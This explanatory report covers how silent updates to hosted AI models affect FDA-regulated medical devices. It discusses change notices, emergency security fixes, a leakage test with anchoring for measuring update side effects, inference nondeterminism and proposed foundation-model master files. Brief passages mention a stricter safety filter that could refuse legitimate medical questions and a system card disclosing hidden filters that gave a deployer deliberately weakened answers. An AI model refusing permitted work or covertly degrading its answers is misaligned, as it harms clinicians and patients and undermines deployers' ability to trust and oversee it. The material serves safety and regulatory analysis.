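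For routing, the provider could list every model that might answer a request. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI named GPT-5.4 mini as the substitute for paying ChatGPT users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A device maker could test its product with each model on the list and reject any that failed. The maker could not plan for an accident like Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025, but the list would at least make clear that the provider had used the wrong model.

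A provider can announce the date of a new generation, and sometimes which old models it will replace, but it cannot describe the behaviour of a model it has not finished training. A device maker's tests for the old model may also miss faults that only the new one has. Hall Render reports that the FDA thinks changes to generative AI may be difficult to specify fully in a PCCP.

Devices in which the model has a very narrow job, such as turning a spoken blood pressure reading into numbers, may be an exception. The maker could define a class of acceptable replacements by their error rate, much as the maker of the skin software defined acceptable cameras. It is less clear whether the FDA would authorise such an open class for a device that suggests diagnoses.

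### Urgent security fixes

The FDA lets device makers install a patch without a new 510(k) if it only strengthens security. Some fixes to a hosted model would qualify, such as repairing a server that exposed one customer's data to another. Other security fixes would also change the model's answers. If attackers found a way around a model's safety rules, the provider might retrain the model or add a stricter filter, and either could make it refuse legitimate medical questions.

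A provider cannot announce the details of a security fix long in advance, because it does not yet know about the flaw. Once it does, publishing a full description could help attackers before the fix is ready. The flaw also remains open during testing, and a two-week delay for tests would be hard to defend if attackers were already using the flaw to read patients' notes.

But an untested fix can do harm too. Suppose a rushed filter wrongly blocks 1% of the 1,000 requests that a device sends each day. The device would lose about ten answers on the first day and about 140 over two weeks. Losing the first ten might be acceptable if the filter closes a serious flaw, but the provider could prevent most of the later losses by telling the device maker quickly.

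The provider could describe in advance an emergency procedure for urgent fixes. It would run a short set of medical tests, release the fix, and tell device makers within a day which kinds of answers might change, without having to explain the flaw at that stage. It would then run the full tests and replace or withdraw the fix if it failed them. Each device maker could decide whether to keep its product running in the meantime.

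This resembles the FDA's idea, which Crowell & Moring describe, of relying more on monitoring after release and less on certainty before it. The case for that is stronger in an emergency, when waiting is itself dangerous, than for a routine update.

A provider might call too many changes urgent. It could guard against this by setting a deadline for the full tests and publishing how often it had used the procedure. If a device's patients could be seriously harmed within hours, notice after the change would be inadequate, and the device would need a fallback that its maker had already tested.

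### Would limits delay safer models?

Providers often update models to make them safer, and limits set in advance could keep those improvements from patients. OpenAI worked with mental health experts on its October 2025 update for people in distress. If it had first needed to satisfy the makers of dozens of medical devices, some users in crisis might have received worse replies in the meantime. Limits based on the old version's behaviour could also preserve its faults.

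Brown and Szewczyk write that a predetermined change control plan can "materially shorten" the wait for improvements to AI medical software. Such a plan can save device makers time because the alternative is often a new FDA submission. A provider can usually update a hosted model without asking anyone, so the same kind of plan would mostly add work.

A provider doesn't have to give every customer the same version at the same time. When OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering in October 2026, it updated the model for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan but left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to Releasebot. It could similarly update ChatGPT at once and let medical device makers keep the old snapshot while they tested the new one. A device maker could return to an earlier version it had already validated with little further testing, so limits on updates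 need not delay the withdrawal of a bad one.

Patients who use those devices would still wait longer for an improvement. The delay would be worthwhile only if the tests were likely to find important problems. An update that makes a chatbot safer for the general public may not make every medical device safer, as the depression treatment example shows. If the old version had a serious known danger, the provider could use the emergency procedure to avoid the delay.

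## Whether an update can be shown to stay within declared limits

A provider that declares a change of tone and promises that medical advice will stay the same needs a way to show afterwards that it kept the promise. It cannot write a test for every kind of request, so it would have to sample real requests and check the responses for changes it had promised not to make.

In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) designed a test to show whether an update stays within declared limits and tried it on models they had updated themselves. They cite the FDA's change control plans as a reason for the work and know of no earlier method that produces such evidence for language models.

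### Declaring a region before training

Before training, the developer describes the requests on which the update may change the model's answers, such as "medical questions". Usama and Qadir call this set of requests a declared change envelope. After training, the developer sends the old and new models the same requests and compares their decisions, which are answers that software can compare automatically, such as the letter a model picks in a multiple-choice question.

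Three quantities describe the result:

- m is the share of all requests that fall inside the declared region.
- The inside rate is the share of requests inside the region on which the decision changes.
- λ, the leakage, is the share of requests outside the region on which the decision changes.

They add up as follows:

total change = m × inside rate + (1 − m) × λ

Leakage includes every changed decision outside the region, even one that corrects an old mistake. The developer can therefore measure it by comparing the two models' outputs, without knowing the right answers. IMVARIA, by contrast, needed a panel of specialists to diagnose its 300 test patients.

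The developer has to fix the region before training. Otherwise it could afterwards list exactly the requests whose answers had changed, call that list the region and report no leakage. Usama and Qadir prevent this by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the region's description. Anyone who later sees the description can recalculate the code to check that the wording hasn't changed. A full update envelope would also include the largest leakage allowed and the tests. Usama and Qadir left the leakage limit out of their hashes, and had to apply one of their tests more strictly to make up for it.

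A developer could also make the test meaningless by declaring a huge region. If the region covers all requests, there are none outside it for the update's effects to leak into. They therefore report m together with λ.

### Why a limit on total change is not enough

A provider could make a simpler promise, for example that the new model will agree with the old one on at least 98% of all requests. This works well for an update that should change nothing. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) points out that two models that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on only 1% of requests, the provider can tell without marking any answers that accuracy cannot have fallen by more than one percentage point.

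In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no marked answers. These updates included retraining on the same data in a different order and storing the weights at lower precision. The check is still worth running because another way of compressing the weights, which an engineer might also expect to be harmless, reduced accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points.

Most updates are supposed to change something, however. Usama and Qadir trained a model called Qwen2.5-7B to file science and technology news under business, as a company with its own filing rules might want. News-sorting requests made up 8.9% of the total, and the update changed the decision on 23.7% of them. Even with no leakage, the total change would be:

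0.089 × 0.237 + 0.911 × 0 = 0.021

At least 2.1% of decisions change, so the update would break a 2% limit simply by working.

A medical update to the same model changed 22.1% of decisions in a region with 18.4% of the requests, or 4.1% of all decisions. Raising the limit to 5% would allow this update, but it would also allow one that changed no decisions inside the region and 6% of those in the remaining 81.6% of requests, or 4.9% of the total. A limit on λ would distinguish the two updates.

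### How many unchanged answers are enough

Suppose the developer wants to show that leakage is below 5%, with at most a 5% chance of approving an update that is over the limit. If leakage were exactly 5%, each randomly chosen request outside the region would have a 95% chance of an unchanged decision. The chance of n unchanged decisions in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, so the developer needs:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

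With 58 requests the left side is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.048. Fifty-nine unchanged decisions in a row are therefore enough.

That answer is valid only if the developer chooses the number beforehand and checks the results once. In practice, people check results as they arrive and stop when the results look good, and each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky run. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2% limit and recalculated a conventional statistical bound after every five requests. This procedure wrongly approved 33% of the updates, instead of the intended 5%.

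Their method allows the developer to look at any time. It compares two explanations of the results. Under the first, leakage is exactly 5%, and the probability of t unchanged decisions in a row is 0.95ᵗ. The second gives equal weight to every possible leakage rate from 0 to 100%, and the average probability of the same results is 1/(t + 1). The developer can approve the update once the second explanation makes the results at least 20 times as probable as the first, which means:

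(t + 1) × 0.95ᵗ ≤ 0.05

If leakage really is 5%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the developer keeps watching. The left side is 0.0503 at t = 157 and 0.0481 at t = 158, so the developer needs 158 unchanged decisions. Being able to look at any time requires 99 extra requests. Usama and Qadir also give a faster version, for a single limit fixed in advance, that would need at most 72 decisions.

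These are best cases because they assume no decision changes. In a simulation with a 2% limit and a true leakage of 1%, the main method needed a median of 2,340 requests and the faster one needed 1,070. The requests must also be a random sample that the developer did not use in training.

### The side effects of narrow training

Usama and Qadir collected 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields or question sets, including medicine, law, science and news. Their experiments mainly used two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have roughly 7 and 8 billion weights. They repeated some tests on other models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

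The models were trained on 2,000 medical exam questions, 2,000 legal questions, 2,000 news articles for the filing rule, or 400 deliberately false facts. Most of the updates used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The methods tested also included retraining every weight, learning from preferred answers, reinforcement learning, and two tools for editing individual facts.

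The table gives the results of one LoRA training run for each of three updates.

| Model and update | Requests inside the region | Decisions changed inside | Decisions changed outside (leakage) | Share of all changes that fell inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, news rule | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
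| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama, news rule | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Across repeated runs and models, about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region, so in most cases training on one subject changed more answers about other subjects than about that subject.

Much of this does not show up in the usual accuracy figures. After Qwen's medical update, accuracy outside the region rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another. A company whose legal product runs on this model would see a slightly better score, while some of its users would get wrong answers to questions the old model had answered correctly.

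The news rule did more obvious damage, reducing Qwen's accuracy outside the region by 10.5 points. In the training articles, "Business" was always option C and "Science/Technology" always option D. Qwen had partly learned to prefer the letter C, and more than 80% of its changed answers on other subjects switched to C. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%. With the false facts, every training answer differed from the one Qwen would have chosen before training, so it learned to avoid its original choice on nearly every subject and did worse than random guessing.

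Other developers' updates have similar side effects. Usama and Qadir tested ten public models adapted from Qwen or Llama and found that 6–14% of decisions had changed. A version adapted to Russian gave different answers to 14.1% of English questions.

The medical and legal updates mostly changed answers on which the old model had been nearly undecided. A description of the update's subject predicted which answers outside the declared region would change hardly better than chance, while a short trial run of the training usually predicted these changes well. A provider could use such a trial to declare a more realistic region, but that region would have to cover 19–40% of all requests to keep leakage to 5%, so it would not limit the update much.

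### Measuring how far the new model has moved

A model gives each possible answer a probability, and its decision is the most probable answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. To calculate it, one multiplies each answer's old probability by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its old probability to its new one, then adds the results. The total is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical.

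Suppose the old model gave answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and the new one gives them 45% and 55%. The KL divergence is:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.55) ≈ 0.045

Usama and Qadir prove that a decision can change only if this number is at least half the square of the gap between the old model's top two answers. Here the gap is 0.2, so the minimum is 0.02. If the old model had given A 95% and B 5%, the minimum would be 0.405. Changing a confident decision therefore takes a larger shift in the probabilities than changing a close one.

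Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of their models and ranked them by average KL divergence outside the declared region. This ranking nearly matched a ranking by leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). A developer can measure KL divergence during training, without knowing the right answers, and drop an unpromising version before running a full audit.

Most of the usual precautions do not control leakage on the relevant requests. Gentler training never brought the leakage of Qwen's news rule below 12.1%. A strong penalty for changing the model's probabilities on the training questions reduced leakage to 1.4%, but it also stopped the update from working. The share of science and technology articles that Qwen filed under business rose by only 2.4 points, compared with 83 without the penalty.

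### Training the new model to keep the old answers

The method that worked best was anchoring. During training, the developer also shows the new model a sample of requests from outside the region and penalises it when its probabilities move away from the old model's. Training then minimises:

error on the new task + β × average KL divergence on the outside requests

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, leakage from the news rule fell from 21.8% to 1.6% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 2.7% on Llama, and the models still learned the rule. Leakage from the medical update fell from 9.9% to 3.3% on Qwen and from 15.9% to 5.2% on Llama. With β = 10, it fell to 2.5% on Llama.

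None of the ordinary LoRA updates passed the test at a 5% limit. With a suitable β, the anchored medical, legal and news updates to both models passed after 200 to 1,750 requests, and they passed again on questions held back until the end. Usama and Qadir also had the models write out their answers to these multiple-choice questions, which is closer to how people use the models. All six anchored updates passed in this setting with the faster version of the test.

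On a larger set of medical questions, anchoring reduced Qwen's accuracy gain from 2.8 points with ordinary training to between 1.5 and 2.2, though Llama showed no such loss. Retraining all of a model's weights took two to three minutes without anchoring and 21 to 23 minutes with enough anchoring to pass. The method also failed in most audits of a third model, Mistral-7B.

An update can pass without improving the model, since a new model identical to the old one would pass easily. In the final tests, three medical updates stayed within the leakage limit, but Usama and Qadir could not confirm that the updates had made the models better at medicine.

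An average can also hide a large change in a small group of requests. After one anchored update with the false facts, Qwen's overall leakage was only 5.3%, but it had changed 89% of its answers to closely related questions. Those questions made up 3.6% of the requests. Questions about drug allergies could make up an equally small share of a hospital's requests. Usama and Qadir advise developers to declare and test such groups separately.

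The limits add up over repeated updates. Four updates with up to 5% leakage each could change up to 20% of the decisions outside all the declared regions, and after 20 updates the combined limit would reach 100%. In a real sequence, four anchored updates changed 4.3% of the decisions outside the regions on Qwen and 5.8% on Llama, compared with 19.0% and 41.1% without anchoring. A provider that kept the original model could test each new version against it directly, as the FDA asks device makers to do.

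### Failing to find harm is not enough

The leakage test shows where decisions changed, but a device maker would still need to test whether the new model performs the device's task well enough. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for deciding this. The first releases a new model unless a test detects harm. The second releases it only if the evidence shows that any decline is within the limit, as IMVARIA's non-inferiority test did.

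In a simulated update for 32 groups of users, with 512 test cases per group, one group's decline was slightly over the limit. The first rule allowed this harmful update in 99.7% of trials, and the second in 2.6%. Noisy results make harm hard to detect, so under the first rule a poor test makes a harmful update more likely to pass.

Providers usually train several versions and choose the best, which makes it more likely that a harmful version will pass testing by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful versions. They released one in 97.5% of trials when they didn't correct for the number of attempts, and in 3.0% when they did.

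The stricter rule needs more data. In the researchers' experiments with real images of handwritten digits, there were too few test cases to rule out a decline, so the rule kept the old model every time, even when average accuracy had improved. A provider can accept that outcome because it can keep the old model running, but a device maker can do so only until the provider retires the snapshot.

### Noise from a model that has not changed

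A hosted model can give two different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed it and the software always picks the most probable word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab) shows that a chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time. But a provider's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers.

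The order of addition matters because the chip rounds after each step. Suppose it kept only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks. Every later word depends on that choice, so long answers differ more than short ones.

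Usama and Qadir measured this noise by rerunning each unchanged model with a different batch size. The table compares the noise with the effect of the ordinary medical update.

| What they compared | Unchanged Qwen | Unchanged Llama | Qwen after medical update | Llama after medical update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a multiple-choice question | 0.7% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Final answer to a maths problem | 4.0% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 16.1% |
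| Short factual answer | 5.2% | 4.6% | 46.5% | 48.5% |
| Substance of an open-ended chat reply | 21.4% | 11.4% | 42.2% | 51.3% |

For chat, the researchers used 2,000 ordinary prompts and had another language model judge whether two replies gave the same facts, recommendations and conclusions. They did not compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, so the exact figures are uncertain. Anchored updates changed the substance of 23–36% of replies, fewer than ordinary updates did, but none passed the test at a limit of 5% or 10%. The unchanged models also failed, so a failure is weak evidence against an update.

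An update that passes on multiple-choice questions may still fail on other formats. Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning to improve a small Qwen model's mathematics. The updated model passed on multiple-choice answers, with 3.4% leakage, but 36.3% of its short factual answers had changed in substance.

A provider can remove the batch noise by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a method that Thinking Machines Lab introduced. Zhao and colleagues found that it cut the amount of work a server could do by up to 74%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs it can slow a whole batch by 56%, which may be why companies mostly use the method for debugging and verification.

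Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, instead handles each new prompt separately and then fills every batch to the same size. In one test, a step that took 19.4 milliseconds on a normal server took 88.4 with the older method and 32.6 with CoRun. A provider could reasonably accept that slowdown for an audit, even if not for every customer. The results match only if the hardware, software and numerical precision also stay the same.

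Open-ended chat would not be easy to certify even if its outputs were perfectly repeatable. Usama and Qadir also made tiny random changes to the models' weights while keeping the batches the same. This changed the substance of 23.2% of Qwen's replies and 27.6% of Llama's. Any real update also alters the weights, so it would probably change about as many replies even if it had no other effect. The researchers suggest measuring only the change beyond this level, or comparing a few important decisions in each reply.

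A device maker might be able to use the second idea. For the program that turns a spoken blood pressure reading into numbers, the numbers are the decision, so the test could work as it does for letters. For the tool that suggests diagnoses, the maker could compare the first diagnosis on each list and ignore the wording. The maker would first have to measure the noise for its own product, and comparing only the first diagnosis would miss a warning that disappeared from the rest of the reply.

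### Proving a limit before the update exists

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding, before an update, a range within which each of the model's weights can move while accuracy on the old task stays above a chosen minimum. The method calculates the worst answers that any combination of weights in those ranges could produce. If a later update moves a weight outside its range, the developer moves it back to the edge.

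The guarantee then holds for any training data and any training method. A provider could publish the minimum accuracy before it knew what the next update would be. Usama and Qadir's test, by contrast, can reject an update only after the developer has paid to train it.

The calculation is hard to apply to large networks because it assumes the worst case at every layer. Its bounds become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, until the early layers can hardly change at all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and on the final layers of an image classifier. For text, they left commercial language models, such as one from OpenAI, unchanged and updated only a single layer that used the models' outputs to detect hate speech or judge the sentiment of a review.

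Their guarantee also covers only average accuracy on the old task, so an update could still replace old errors with new ones as long as the total stayed acceptable. Unlike the leakage test, it requires marked answers.

They say the FDA allows planned updates only if the maker can show in advance that the updates are safe. This overstates the requirement, because a PCCP relies on testing each new version rather than on a proof that covers every possible update. A statistical test like Usama and Qadir's is closer to the FDA's scheme, and they have tried theirs on complete language models.

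### Who can run the test

The leakage test needs the old model, the new model and a sample of real requests to send to both. A device maker that runs an open-weight model has all three. One that moves between two snapshots of a hosted model can also run the test while both are available. After a silent update, the device maker can no longer use the old version and can only look for signs of change in the hosted model's behavior. The provider, or an auditor given access by the provider, would have to run the test. Whoever runs it, only the provider can declare the region before training.

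A general certificate from the provider would not be enough for a medical device. If a device's requests made up 1% of the provider's traffic, all of its answers could change while overall leakage stayed below 5%. The device maker would need the provider to test the device's requests as a separate group. A tool that sends 1,000 requests a day would produce enough requests within two days to test most of the anchored updates in Usama and Qadir's experiments. But the requests may contain patients' notes, so the hospital would have to agree to share them, or the device maker would have to keep a set of requests without personal details for the provider or auditor to use.

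The 5% limit is also loose for medicine. For a device with 1,000 requests a day, all outside the declared region, it would allow up to 50 changed answers a day. Usama and Qadir think limits much below 1% can't be achieved without removing the batch noise, and a 1% limit would still allow up to ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on the device and on what its other tests show about the changed answers.

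A provider would normally run the comparison on test servers before release, so a pass would not rule out faults that begin later, such as Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025. To catch a fault like that, the provider would have to keep a set of the old model's answers and repeat the comparison through the servers its customers use.

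## What providers tell regulators and customers

A provider that compares its old and new models before a release knows more about the update than a device maker can find out afterwards, but this knowledge protects patients only if the provider shares it. A device maker with a PCCP has to tell the FDA what it plans to change, and should tell users what it has changed. A model provider that sells no medical device has no such duty to the FDA, and most of what it publishes is meant for its customers in general.

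### What providers publish when a model changes

Release notes are short, dated entries about what a company has changed. OpenAI's have improved since the unannounced GPT-4o update of April 2025 and now cover even changes of style, such as fewer bullet points. That is about all someone who chats with the model needs to know, but the maker of a product that uses the model to write lists of medicines would also want to know how often the new version ignores an instruction to write a list, and whether the old version is still available for comparison.

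A release note can only cover changes the company knows it has made. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened one of ChatGPT's thinking times, and even an honest release note at the time would have left out that change.

Developers publish much more in a system card, the technical document released with a new model that covers its tests, limitations and safeguards. But a system card describes the model at release, and a deployer can easily miss an important detail. For example, a deployer who overlooked the passage on hidden filters in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 would have had no sign that it was receiving deliberately weakened answers.

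When a hosted model malfunctions, the provider usually posts a brief notice on its status page and sometimes publishes a full explanation later. Anthropic's detailed account of its 2025 faults gave only the overall shares of requests and users affected, so customers couldn't tell from it which of their own answers to check. Anthropic could count the misrouted requests, so it may have had the records to give each customer a list of its own affected requests.

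The table compares what a device maker would need with what it could learn from these documents.

| What the device maker needs to know | Why it matters | What the provider published |
|---|---|---|
| When the change took effect, and on which platforms | To separate answers from before and after | Usually a date |
| Which part changed: weights, filter, routing or something else | To choose the right tests | Sometimes, and mostly after a fault |
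| How much the answers changed on medical tasks | To judge whether the device is still safe | Generally nothing for small updates |
| How long the old version will remain available | To compare the two versions | A date, if the provider is retiring a snapshot |
| Which of its own requests a fault affected | To tell doctors which answers to check | At best, a share of all requests |

A silent update can also make the device's labelling wrong, because the performance figures there describe an older version of the model and the maker doesn't know they are out of date.

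### How a master file works

The FDA and Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, have both noted that device makers often know little about another company's foundation model. The FDA has long dealt with a similar problem in physical products, where a supplier may be unwilling to show its customers how it makes a component. The supplier can send the details to the FDA in a confidential master file, which product makers may refer to with the supplier's permission.

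Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a company that makes gel capsules for medicines. It might not want to share its ingredients or its process, but the FDA has to know about them to assess a drug in one of its capsules. The procedure has four steps:

1. The capsule maker files the details with the FDA.
2. It gives a drug company a letter that authorises the FDA to consult the file for that company's application.
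3. The drug company submits the letter with its application, in place of the details.
4. The FDA's reviewers read the application together with the relevant part of the file.

The drug company never has to see the recipe. If reviewers find a problem in the file, they explain it fully to the capsule maker and tell the drug company only its general subject.

The FDA does not approve drug master files. Under 21 CFR 314.420, it ordinarily reviews one only in connection with an application. A capsule could suit one drug and react badly with another, so its recipe alone can't show whether the finished medicine is safe.

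Under the same regulation, if the holder adds, changes or deletes any information in the file, it must notify in writing every company it has authorised to refer to that information. It must also give the FDA a list of those companies. Suppose the capsule maker switches to a different type of gelatin. The drug company learns of the switch, tests whether the new capsules dissolve at the same rate, and decides whether it needs to amend its own application. Meanwhile, it can keep using the old capsules it has in stock.

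Device master files offer the same confidentiality and also require the holder's permission. For premarket approval, under 21 CFR 814.20, the FDA will not consider another company's file as part of an application unless that company authorises this in writing. Unlike the drug rule, however, this regulation doesn't require the holder to notify customers of changes. The device maker, as the weaker party, has to negotiate for that promise in the supplier agreements that its quality rules call for where applicable.

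### The proposed file for foundation models

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File could help it review devices built on other companies' models. Either the model's developer or the company that runs the platform could submit one, according to Arnold & Porter. Hall Render lists the information that the FDA suggests:

- the model's architecture and the origins of its training data
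- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails
- its results on health care tests, including results for different groups of patients
- its safety guardrails
- the provider's commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

According to Innolitics, the FDA calls one of these items "update notification commitments". A provider could therefore promise in the file to warn device makers about changes, although the proposal does not require it to file anything. Covington adds that the provider might submit the information as a model card, which is much like a system card.

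As with a capsule, the file would not clear the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

A provider may not have to wait for a new policy, because the FDA's proposal would use the existing master file programme. Innolitics reports that when it consulted the FDA in 2024 about a project that used a foundation model, the agency suggested in its minutes a master file for a model that is a component of another company's device.

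These files would give the FDA information that it can't get from most device makers. One file could also serve many applications, so device makers wouldn't each have to ask the same provider the same questions.

For a diagnosis tool that reaches one company's model through another company's cloud, the FDA might need a separate file from each company. Anthropic's misrouting of requests in 2025 affected customers of Amazon Bedrock far more than those of Google Cloud, and a description of the model's weights would not have revealed that difference.

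Confidentiality can keep a device maker from learning about weaknesses it needs to test for. Suppose a provider discloses in its file that the model often misreads doses for small children. The FDA's reviewers would know this, but the device maker, which has to write the tests and the impact assessment, might not. During review of the original application, the reviewers could ask for a test on children's doses without explaining why. But if the provider disclosed the weakness two years later, the device maker would have no application under review, so nobody would prompt it to run that test.

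### Why a provider would file

In question 25, the FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose", as Innolitics quotes it. The capsule maker has a strong incentive because drug companies are its main customers, they can't complete an application without information about the capsule, and they can buy from a competitor that has a file. A provider of general-purpose models, however, may earn very little of its revenue from medical devices. Filing would create a record of its model's weaknesses, and promising to give notice of changes would limit how quickly it could make them.

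Some providers might file anyway. Innolitics suggests that the information could set a developer apart from its competitors if it wants other companies to take its model through FDA review. OpenAI's release of model configurations for health care in November 2026 indicates that at least one large provider wants customers in this field. But a provider could want those customers and still decline to file if they could get their devices authorised without its help.

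The FDA could make a file more valuable by requiring more evidence for devices whose provider has not submitted one. But this would penalize the device maker for the provider's decision, which a small company might be unable to change. A reward may work better. For example, the FDA could allow a broader PCCP when the provider has promised advance notice and early access to new versions, because the device maker could then test each change. This would give device makers a reason to prefer such a provider and the provider a reason to compete for their business.

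### What the public comments asked for

The FDA accepted comments on the discussion paper until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500. RAPS described the views as competing. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care organisations and device companies all commented.

Groups that represent doctors and hospitals asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is a reasonable argument against leaving the problem to doctors, who see only their own patients and may not know which model a product uses. But two companies may have made the tool, the device maker and the model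 provider. The device maker is better equipped to test whether a summary leaves out an allergy, while only the provider knows when it has changed a filter. A rule that holds "developers" responsible therefore has to specify what each company must do.

Physician and hospital groups also made recommendations. The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk. For model updates, that could mean strict requirements for a device that adjusts insulin doses and lighter ones for a device that suggests a cream for poison ivy, both of which are FDA examples. The American Hospital Association submitted its recommendations on the last day, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

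In a letter to the FDA the previous December, the hospital association had already asked for risk-based standards for how vendors and developers evaluate AI devices after deployment (AHA, 2025). It also asked the agency to "align incentives" for this work. Such standards would make it more likely that someone would notice a decline in a device's performance. They would affect model providers only indirectly, because a model provider is not usually the device's vendor or developer.

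The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, represents both device manufacturers and foundation model providers, so any agreement to give notice of updates would have its members on both sides. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports a risk-based approach but warns against sharp lines between categories, because a small difference in how a maker describes its device could then lead to much heavier requirements. It wants requirements to increase gradually with risk, and it wants industry and standards bodies to help the FDA develop evaluation methods.

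The same approach could produce a standard notice for model updates, listing the date, the affected platforms, the parts changed and the results of agreed tests. Small device makers would benefit most, since they could ask for the standard notice instead of negotiating their own. The notice would help them only with providers that chose to adopt it.

The Chamber also asks the FDA to consider the whole path from a device's output to a clinical decision, including whether anyone reviews the output and how qualified they are. A reviewer makes some silent updates less dangerous, but might not notice if the software stopped suggesting a rare diagnosis.

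Some of the industry's views date from before the discussion paper. RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, argued after the advisory committee's November 2024 meeting that the FDA's existing framework could already address many of the principles under discussion. Under that framework, AdvaMed's members have to obtain notice of model changes from their suppliers by contract. Innolitics, which works for device makers, prepared for the possibility of changes without notice by asking the FDA in October 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect that a cloud company had unexpectedly changed a model.

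The closest thing model providers have to a shared position comes from the Consumer Technology Association (CTA). In its comments on an earlier FDA consultation, CTA (2025) wrote that it represents several leading developers of AI, including foundation models. In another letter, the CTA asked the FDA to check first whether existing oversight already covers generative AI devices, and to avoid "overly restrictive requirements" in any new framework. It accepted that features such as model drift might call for adapted guidance. That position does not rule out a duty to give notice, but a trade association's letter does not bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

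Independent experts had doubts about leaving the matter to companies. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for selling products that continue to work well, and that in her experience "that's not always happening". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expected the FDA to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

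The disagreement over responsibility is partly about two different duties, ensuring that the device performs well and giving notice when the model changes. There is a strong case for holding the device maker responsible for performance, because it chose the model, knows its patients and holds the authorisation. But it can't reasonably be held responsible for failing to report a change that nobody told it about. The model provider could be responsible for giving accurate and prompt notice without having to judge whether a change is safe in every medical product.

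### Would a voluntary file reach silent updates?

A promise of notice would help most with changes that the provider plans. Before retraining a model to change its tone or adding a safety filter, the provider could warn each device maker 30 days ahead and let it try the new version. Early access matters as much as the warning, because a device maker that knew only the date could do little except prepare its staff to test the model that day. Unlike the drug company with its old capsules, it would have no stock of the previous version to use while it tested.

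How much the promise covered would depend on how detailed the file was, because the drug rule applies when information in the file changes. If a model provider described its safeguards only as "filters that screen requests", it could retrain those filters every week without changing the file. If the file instead listed every setting on every server, device makers would receive so many notices that they would stop reading them.

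A test could be a better trigger for notices. The provider would give the old and new versions the same set of medical questions, and send a notice whenever their answers differed by more than the old version's answers differ between two runs. This would catch a large effect from a change that engineers considered routine, such as the adjustment that greatly increased Anthropic's misrouting on August 29, 2025. The provider would have to run the test often, on the servers that customers use.

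No master file could give advance notice of accidents such as that misrouting, which the provider discovers only afterwards.

The FDA might be slow to notice a change even if the provider updated its file promptly. If the agency treats these files as it treats drug master files, reviewers will normally open one only when an application refers to it. A device maker with a PCCP may not submit another application for years, since the plan exists to avoid them, and an amendment to the provider's file could go unread until then.

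Telling the regulator is therefore no substitute for telling the device maker or the public, as the table shows.

| Who learns of the change | What they can do about it | What they would get from a confidential master file |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA | Question the device maker, or require action if the device is unsafe | The full contents, normally when an application refers to the file |
| The device maker | Test the device, switch to a fallback, suspend it or warn doctors | Nothing directly, unless the provider also promises to notify it |
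| Hospitals, doctors and patients | Watch for unusual results or choose another product | Nothing directly |

Providers should tell the device maker about a change first, because it can act within hours and knows which answers would be dangerous. A provider may also be more willing to share details with a few device makers under a confidentiality agreement than to publish them, especially when it is fixing a security flaw. The FDA needs to know about fewer changes, mainly those that could make a device unsafe or take it outside its change control plan.

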